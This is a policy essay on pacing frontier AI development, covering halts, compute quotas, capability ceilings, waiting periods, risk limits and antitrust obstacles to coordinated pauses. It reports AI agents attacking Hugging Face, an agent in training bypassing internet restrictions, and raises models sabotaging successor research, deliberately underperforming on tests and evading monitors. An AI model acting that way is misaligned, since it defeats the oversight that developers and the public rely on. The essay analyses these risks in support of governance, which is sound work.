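On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", and more than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day. The signatories included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

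The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one later. The letter didn't specify a method or a speed, which probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and the incident had alarmed people throughout the industry.

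By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down immediately. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done little damage only because they were not more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

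Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Current models show what can go wrong, so he argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, developers would use the time to improve alignment, testing and interpretability, the science of what happens inside a model. He proposed embedding evaluators at every frontier developer, then setting common limits among developers in democracies, then attempting global coordination. Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

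Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. The law would also require independent tests and embedded evaluators. The remaining two principles are about pace. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The other would let the authorities block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay.

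Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that the company's smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the delay.

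The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see when training starts. It accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A regulator would need stronger evidence, so it could have each developer file its training schedule in confidence and ask evaluators inside the company to confirm the dates.

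### A temporary halt

The AI Futures Project would start with a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, including those used internally. The government could require companies to devote all their computing power to serving outside customers, which would leave none for training. Auditors could then treat any training run as a violation, without judging how capable the model was or whether the research was about safety. The group thinks the US government could impose this halt with almost no preparation, and intends it mainly as a stopgap until a better system is ready.

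A halt on training would delay AI progress by less time than the halt lasted. Companies could generate and store training data in the meantime, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Companies could then use the data and the efficiency gains when the halt ended. The regulator could soften this rebound by letting training resume in stages.

Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The mathematician Olle Häggström also wants developers to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is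 willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and merely easing off the accelerator.

The two sides disagree mostly about whether developers can learn to control much more capable models while building them. Amodei's point that there is still a lot to learn from current models also supports staying at the present level for a while. His stronger objection is that other countries would not stop. A halt needs a stated condition for ending, or it will probably end when political support runs out, whether or not the models are safer.

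### Compute quotas

A longer-lasting option from the AI Futures Project is to limit how much computing power goes into research on better models. As an example, it suggests that developers use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would have to use 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for safety, and could use the other 5,000 to improve its models. It would still earn money from its existing models.

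Auditors with access to the company's systems would check what the chips were doing. They would also have to stop the company from using the customers' share to improve its models. For example, the company could have an outside firm use its model to produce training data and then buy that data, or it could train on records of what customers did. The proposal would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

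The safety share is harder to enforce, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results and nearly all the code instead of asking auditors to classify each project. A company that secretly worked on capability would pay for the computing and then have to share what it learned with its competitors.

This is clever, but it could make the safety research less useful, because a company that has to publish its code will be reluctant to test safety methods on its most advanced systems. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, allowing some secrecy with approval, and raising the share to 25% if the arrangement works.

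Quotas also weaken as companies buy more chips. Suppose a quota cuts the share of a company's chips used for capability research from half to 5%. If the company triples its total number of chips every year, it will have as many research chips as before in about two years. ChinaTalk also notes that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing power loses less ground than one might expect.

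The regulator could respond by measuring capability and tightening the quotas whenever capability grew too fast. The AI Futures Project recommends this, but admits that keeping the percentage constant would add most of the extra time while capability is relatively low. It would rather have that time later, when AI systems are more dangerous but also more helpful for safety research. It is confident that aggressive pacing should begin once a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, a trial safety quota of 5–20% would give regulators some practice.

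### A ceiling on capability

A ceiling bars developers from building models above a set level of capability until they meet a safety condition. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed basing shared ceilings on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a ceiling until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The condition might be that they have a replacement for today's monitors of models' written reasoning, as these monitors are becoming less dependable. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become, UA.News reported.

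Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each token, testers look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p₁ to pₙ are those probabilities, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model predicts four tokens in a row and gives the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of its inverse, 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Lower perplexity means a better model, so a regulator would cap capability by setting a minimum perplexity.

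Researchers usually report this number's logarithm, which they also call pretraining loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's test text, which is its own internal code. OpenAI began getting groundbreaking results in mathematics with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. In natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69, which is in that range.

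Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because it remains useful as models improve, whereas the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by the time of GPT-4. Perplexity also reflects better training methods, which a limit on training compute would not account for. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed in December that most Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 机器之心. A ceiling at that level, which is the threshold in American laws, would not have stopped them.

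Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls perplexity an excellent research tool but says it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the scores that Kaplan compared. The capability score combines the results of many benchmarks.

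| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A perplexity limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was much more capable. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit over those years would have missed nearly all the company's progress.

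Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would assign a very low probability to every Z in the test text, so it would look much weaker than it was. They think a perplexity limit would be worth having but would do less good than other kinds of pacing.

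The remaining danger is that companies would stay within the limit but do more reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, this training can teach a model to chase its score or pursue goals that its developer didn't intend. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining were slightly less misaligned, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the better models are also more aware of being tested, so the trend is hard to interpret. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also cites Anthropic's reply that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

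Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and that developers' scores are hard to compare. Microsoft showed that comparison is possible by reporting 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, split into tokens the same way. For other companies, thezvi cites a suggestion from Microsoft's AI chief to measure error per byte of text instead, on a shared test set.

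According to IT之家, Kaplan would prefer a mix of measures, including capability scores for fully trained models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and evidence on how much AI is speeding up research. This is similar to Pachocki's "other measurements". A regulator could use perplexity as an early warning during pretraining, and a capability score after reinforcement learning to decide whether a model had reached the ceiling. It would also have to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming, as with any capability test.

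### Making new models wait

A waiting period lets a company finish a model but not use it straight away to build a better one. Anthropic has adopted an experimental version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future models. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei says he wants Congress to require a longer wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and to let a qualified agency extend it substantially. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

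To see what these periods would do, suppose that each generation needs the one before it, takes T months to build and must then wait W months. The number of generations a year is:

12 ÷ (T + W)

If a generation takes four months to build, a company with no waiting period produces three a year. A three-month wait lengthens each cycle to seven months, which cuts this to about 1.7 a year. The table also shows the case where AI makes research so fast that a generation takes one month.

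| Waiting period | Generations a year if each takes 4 months to build | If each takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 9 months | 0.9 | 1.2 |

In this model, a waiting period has the largest effect when AI is speeding up research most. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should expect the rule to be a small burden. Even if building a new generation took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. A 14-day wait would hardly limit the pace, since it would allow about 26.

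Häggström similarly calculates that if six more generations would take AI beyond human control, waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days. By the same reasoning, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or two he hoped for in September. Anthropic's own 14-day rule would fall short of that goal, although Amodei calls it a first small step.

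The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models. Suppose a new generation takes four months with help from the newest model and six months with help from the previous one. During a three-month wait, the company could do half the work with the older model, then finish the other half in two months with the newest. Each generation would take five months instead of the seven in the simple model, so the company would produce 2.4 a year instead of 1.7. The wait would add only one month per generation, or half a year over six generations.

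The better the older models become, the less a wait slows the company down. A regulator that relied on waiting periods would need to check how much faster research goes with the newest model than with older ones, and lengthen the wait if the difference is small. But once older models can do most of the research themselves, even a longer wait won't slow the company much, and the regulator would have to limit computing power or capability as well.

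The rule would have other benefits even if it slowed progress only a little. Testers would have time to examine a model before it could sabotage research on its successor or train the successor to share its goals. The AI Futures Project adds that the public might get access to a model before its developer could use it for research. People outside the company could then discover its faults during the delay.

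Enforcement depends on what counts as research into better models. Anthropic exempts work on safety, alignment and security, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work qualifies. Auditors could classify samples of the model's activity. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some practice, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse.

The law should start the wait only when training ends and forbid companies to use unfinished versions for this research, because a half-trained model can already be useful. A company could also split a large improvement into several small ones, none of which counts as a "significantly" better model. As with release tests, the regulator should compare each version with the last one that went through the full process.

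### A ceiling on risk

Limits on compute, capability and AI research all rely on slower progress being safer, which isn't always the case. Suppose a company catches its model trying to give its successor the wrong goals. Switching the model off until someone had fixed the problem would help much more than spending less on training. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that a well-run limit on risk itself would be the best form of pacing.

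Under this proposal, several independent assessors would work inside each company and estimate the chance that its operations in a coming period would cause a catastrophe. The regulator would combine their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight at every company. A company whose combined estimate exceeded the limit would have to reduce its risk, perhaps by monitoring its agents more closely or using a design that is less efficient but easier for people to understand. A company with a convincing safety case could move faster.

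The AI Futures Project's example limit is a 1% chance per company per month of an irreversible AI takeover. If three companies each ran that risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 42%. The group admits that this is enormously high and contrasts it with the FAA's limit for catastrophic aircraft failures, one in a billion per flight hour. It chose 1% because it estimates a 75% risk at full speed and doubts that the United States could get much below 40% acting alone while staying ahead of China.

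Few people would accept a law that openly allowed such a risk, and nobody can measure it well enough to tell 1% from 3%. The assessors would be guessing about an event that has never happened, under pressure from companies with billions of dollars at stake. Developers could also easily write bad risk reports on purpose. In a critique of Amodei's November essay, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined developer to game. An official could also use a subjective estimate to punish a company the government disliked, while a compute quota would apply equally to everyone.

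Publishing the assessors' separate estimates and reasons would make favouritism easier to spot, but would not make the estimates accurate. For now, a regulator could use risk assessments to decide when to tighten a waiting period or a capability ceiling, but base the limit itself on something it can measure. It could also stop a model whenever testers found concrete evidence of sabotage, without first agreeing on a probability.

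### How the FAA capped Boeing's production

The FAA, which regulates American aviation, recently limited how fast Boeing could build one of its planes, then raised the limit as safety improved. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024 because workers at Boeing's factory had left out four bolts. Later that month, the FAA announced that it would not let Boeing increase production of the MAX beyond 38 planes a month. Boeing could keep building planes, but it had to fix its quality problems before it could speed up.

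The FAA sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories and to those of the supplier that made the plane's body. After a six-week audit found many failures to follow manufacturing rules, the agency gave Boeing 90 days to write an improvement plan. The two then agreed on measures to track, including parts shortages, hours spent redoing faulty work, employee proficiency, and the number of unfinished jobs that moved down the assembly line with a plane.

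Boeing stayed well below the cap for more than a year, partly because of a strike, and didn't reach 38 planes a month until May 2025. The FAA waited to see whether Boeing could hold that rate, then raised the cap to 42 in October 2025 after FAA inspectors had reviewed the production lines. Boeing planned to ask for later increases in steps of about five planes a month, at least six months apart.

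An AI regulator could copy much of this procedure. It could agree with developers in advance on what to track, such as the number of serious security flaws, how often monitors catch a misbehaving agent, and how quickly staff respond. It could slightly raise a capability ceiling or shorten a waiting period after several months of good results, and undo the change if results worsened.

The FAA had two advantages that an AI regulator would lack. First, anyone can count the planes that leave a factory, while a developer may dispute what a capability score means. Second, planes built at 42 a month have the same design as planes built at 38 a month, so a good record at the lower rate is strong evidence about the higher one. A more capable AI model may behave in ways that no earlier model did, so even a developer with a perfect record would have to pass new tests at every step.

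## Coordinating the pace across competing developers

The FAA's production cap applied only to Boeing, and Airbus remained free to build as many planes as it could sell. A cap on one AI developer would similarly help its rivals, and so would a voluntary slowdown by one developer.

### Why each developer may race

Suppose two equally advanced developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down for a year. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, in billions of dollars, after subtracting their expected losses from accidents. The numbers are invented.

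| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| **A races** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If developer B slows down, developer A gets 10 by racing and 8 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 2 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 4 each, although they could have had 8 each by both slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied to the leading developers in July.

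A penalty can change the result if inspectors are likely enough to catch a developer that races. In this example, racing always pays 2 more than slowing down. If inspectors catch a racing developer with probability q and fine it F, it will prefer to slow down when:

q × F > 2

The fine has to exceed $4 billion if the chance of detection is 50%, and $40 billion if the chance is 5%. Few legislatures would approve a $40 billion fine, and few companies could pay it. Better inspection raises the chance of detection, so a fine that companies can pay becomes large enough to be effective.

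Inspection can also work without penalties if developers are worried enough about accidents. Suppose racing while the other slows down is worth only 7 instead of 10. Each developer would then slow down if it had proof that the other was doing so. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in June it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did too. But a company that secretly wanted to race would have good reason to say the same thing, so a regulator should still have penalties available.

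If a rule binds both developers from the same date and both obey it, neither needs to fear being the only one to slow down. In his September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei argues that regulation is the most effective way to pace AI because it also covers companies that won't cooperate.

Developers might coordinate without a regulator if they could punish cheating by going back to racing. In the original table, a developer that cheats for a year gains 2, then loses 4 in every later year that both race. This threat works only if the developer cares about the later years. A developer that expects AI to start building its own successors within months might think a single year of cheating would settle the contest.

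The model fails when one developer is far ahead. If A leads by a year, it could spend three months on safety and still be ahead, so slowing down might be worth 9 to A and racing only 8, whatever B does. A would then slow down without any agreement. B might refuse a joint slowdown because it would keep B in second place. But developers may not know who is ahead, since their best models are often unreleased, and a developer that wrongly thinks it is behind will race. A regulator that has tested every developer's models would know which one is ahead.

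The table also leaves out harm to everyone else, so even the pace that both companies prefer could be too fast for the public.

### What companies did alone in 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

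OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. Sam Altman said a new model would still come out soon but the pause would affect later ones, according to the Chinese business report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth. It had taken in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic. 刘 adds that some commenters suspected companies might use safety pauses to explain away training runs that had gone badly, a possibility outsiders can't rule out.

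Anthropic did not join the pause. It argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI stopped again after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to another organisation's chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that staff only stopped the run about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and abandoned the model involved. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training resumed on 1 October without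 access to the live internet.

According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI later said this pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but it gave no figure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident. OpenAI also complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A regulator could at least tell OpenAI whether they do.

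In November, Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company called this a precaution rather than a response to an incident, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models. Before its shares went on sale, Anthropic had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. The shares rose about 7% on the day the delay was reported, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

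According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google still released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers had little reason to notice its delay.

The simplest form of the prisoner's dilemma predicts that none of these voluntary pauses would happen. They probably happened because a serious incident would do the company responsible a lot of harm, while a delay of a few weeks does it little harm when its closest rival is a few months behind. Short voluntary pauses are therefore plausible, especially after a scare. But there is little reason to expect a company to give up its whole lead, and no rival paused because another company had.

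### The four versions of coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a GovAI paper, proposed a way for one developer's discovery to slow all of them down. It has five steps:

1. Testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
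3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer and outside experts investigate what went wrong and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that started the pause.

The paper then describes four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who tells the other developers? | Who makes them comply? | Who decides when to resume? |
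|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody directly; test results are public | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | The regulator | The regulator, with powers to investigate and fine | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

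Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least. Its record is poor. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter asking developers to pause training for six months, but Felstead notes that no developer paused. A contract is stronger, but a company could break it and pay the damages. Alaga and Schuett consider a mutual auditor the best compromise between what would be useful and what could realistically happen soon, though they eventually want a legal requirement. When they wrote, they thought only ARC Evals, now METR, could do the auditor's job.

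The events of August exposed a difficulty with the third step. The scheme requires other developers to pause "similar" models, but the paper does not define the word. Anthropic, which had disclosed incidents in July, would presumably have replied that its models and safeguards were different enough to continue. It may have been right, but under voluntary pausing, nobody independent would have had the power to check. Under a pausing agreement, an independent arbitrator would have had to settle the dispute without a definition. A regulator could give every developer, say, ten days to pass the test that the first model had failed, and pause only those that failed.

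Competitors could also misuse the scheme. A developer that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and a leader might trigger one to hold back its rivals. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers. A simpler safeguard is to have the regulator or an assigned evaluator repeat a developer's test before the result can stop the others.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

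Two developers that agree to slow down face the same payoffs as two companies that fix prices. Each could gain by undercutting the other, but both do better if neither does. Antitrust law is designed to keep companies in this dilemma because their customers benefit from it.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal in themselves, usually without considering any justification. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement to stop developing and selling products.

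Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, finds that the antitrust risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. A company that decides on its own to pause runs little risk because it has agreed to nothing. A formal agreement between companies to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another from selling its product. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, had thought separate contracts with a third party would avoid the problem. The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notice to the others and penalties for leaving, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

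Companies can't count on safety as an antitrust defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more receptive to a monitored AI pause, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on third parties. But a company's lawyers must also consider the risk of years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and suits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy.

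A company that obeys a regulator's binding order has not conspired with anyone, provided Congress gave the regulator the power to issue that order. Informal encouragement from officials is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices, and the Supreme Court said that even tacit approval would not have protected them. If the White House asked all developers to slow down and they agreed among themselves to comply, they would therefore be exposed to antitrust liability.

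The regulator must also set the pace itself. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that a North Carolina dental board run mostly by practising dentists could be sued for driving out cheaper competitors, because the state did not actively supervise it. That case was about state boards, but a standards body with developers on its board would invite a similar challenge if it set the pace without close federal supervision.

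### The waiver, the lawsuit and the routes already open

Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers can discuss safety. Altman said that safety work does not have to wait for one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

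The claim looks weak on the public evidence. The subscribers have to show an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough even to start a case. The companies' behaviour wasn't very similar anyway, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 four days after the suit while OpenAI had stopped training. A 1961 ruling about railways that had campaigned against truckers also allows competitors to jointly ask the government for a law that would benefit them. These defences would not necessarily cover private discussions about when to stop, and the suit gives companies a reason to avoid even lawful ones.

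Under an antitrust waiver from the executive branch, federal officials could promise not to sue developers, but customers and states still could, and only Congress can change that. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has voiced doubts about the idea. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create an AI cartel that benefits Anthropic.

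Existing law offers several narrower routes:

- **Guidance.** The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into new ones. Felstead wants these to explain when courts should weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright.
- **A review letter.** Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs.
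- **Joint research.** A law from 1984, since broadened, limits damages to the actual loss for research ventures that notify the government. It would suit shared safety tests, which are among the forms of cooperation listed by Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. It was not written for agreements to keep products off the market.
- **The Defense Production Act.** This lets the government approve voluntary agreements for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Nobody has used it to make an industry slow down, and a court might not accept that.

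The experts' position makes sense for sharing safety research and incident reports, where clear guidance would probably remove most of the fear of antitrust liability. But a common pace for releases needs a statute. An antitrust exemption would let developers choose the limits themselves and keep them secret, while a regulator would have to publish its orders and defend them in court.

### A procedure for setting a common pace

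Whichever limit the regulator uses, it needs to know what developers are planning, and it has to impose the limit without favouring any of them. The law could require the following steps:

1. **Confidential filing.** Every three months, each developer files its planned training runs, with start dates, expected compute and expected capability, as well as the dates when it intends to use each model internally and release it. It updates the filing if a date moves by more than two weeks. Inspectors check the plans against bookings of computing power.
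2. **Common triggers.** The regulator publishes in advance what would lead to a slowdown. Examples are a model that passes a stated level of capability, a confirmed case of sabotage, or a finding that testers can no longer monitor the newest models.
3. **One start date.** An order takes effect for every covered developer at the same hour, no more than three days after publication. Developers save the current state of any affected training run, so that they can continue later without losing work.
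4. **Models already in review.** Reviewers keep working during the slowdown, and a model that passes can go on sale when the order ends. Models that customers already use stay available unless the trigger concerned them.
5. **Scheduled review.** Every 30 days, the regulator publishes what has changed and whether it still needs the order.
6. **Expiry.** The order lapses after 90 days. The regulator can renew it twice on new evidence, and after that only the legislature can.

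The short notice is important because developers with a month's warning would put all their computing power into training before the deadline. In that month, they could complete a quarter of a four-month run.

The filings would be among the most valuable commercial secrets in the industry, and a careless regulator could help developers act as a cartel. If each developer learned when its rivals planned to launch, they could space out their releases and keep prices high without speaking to each other. The staff who read one company's filing should therefore not talk to other companies, and only a small central group should see all the filings.

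Even the order can reveal information about a developer. If there are three developers and the regulator announces that one has crossed a threshold, each of the other two knows it was one of two rivals. The regulator could reduce this problem by announcing non-urgent decisions on a fixed day each month. It should tell the other developers which danger to test for, but not how the first developer trained its model.

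The expiry date partly addresses an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. When an order expires automatically, officials have to justify keeping the power, though they can still issue a bad order in the first place.

### Three developers at different stages

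Suppose three developers are at different stages on 1 March. Training takes each of them four months, and a release review takes one more.

- Developer A has finished a model that scores 165 on a capability index. Its review ends on 1 April.
- Developer B is halfway through training a model that it expects to score 158.
- Developer C will start training on 1 May and expects to score 155.

The regulator could stop all frontier training and releases for three months, until 1 June. Or it could bar any model above 160 until developers have better monitoring, which in this example takes until 1 September.

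| Developer | Release with no limit | With a common three-month halt | With a common ceiling of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 April | 1 June, two months late | 1 September, five months late |
| B | 1 June | 1 September, three months late | 1 June, on time |
| C | 1 October | 1 November, one month late | 1 October, on time |

B loses the most under the halt. It has a half-trained model and idle chips, and it falls another month behind A. C loses little because it wasn't going to train in March or April anyway, and it gains two months on B. A would have been in review for the first month, so it loses only two months of sales. Because the same date affects the three companies quite differently, each would lobby for the date that suits it, which is a good reason to set the date by published triggers instead of negotiation.

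The whole loss from the ceiling falls on A, the leader. B gets to sell the best new model on the market for three months, although A finished a better one first. This could be fair if A's model is the most dangerous, but it gives A a strong reason to dispute the score or hide what its model can do. Letting a few supervised customers use A's model in the meantime would reduce A's loss.

The regulator could instead set the ceiling at 165, so that A could release on time and the others could catch up. This version would be the easiest to pass because nobody would lose anything immediately. It would also leave the most capable model on the market and limit only its successors. The higher ceiling is better if the problem is how fast models are improving, but if the problem is A's present model, the regulator should choose the lower one and accept that A will complain.

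A halt is probably best for an emergency that may affect everyone, because the regulator can impose it before measuring anything. A ceiling is better for a slowdown of more than a few months, because it leaves developers free to work on anything below the dangerous level.

### The licensing pause after Three Mile Island

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, suspended new licences while it worked out what had gone wrong. The suspension applied to every applicant, including those with a different reactor design and a clean record.

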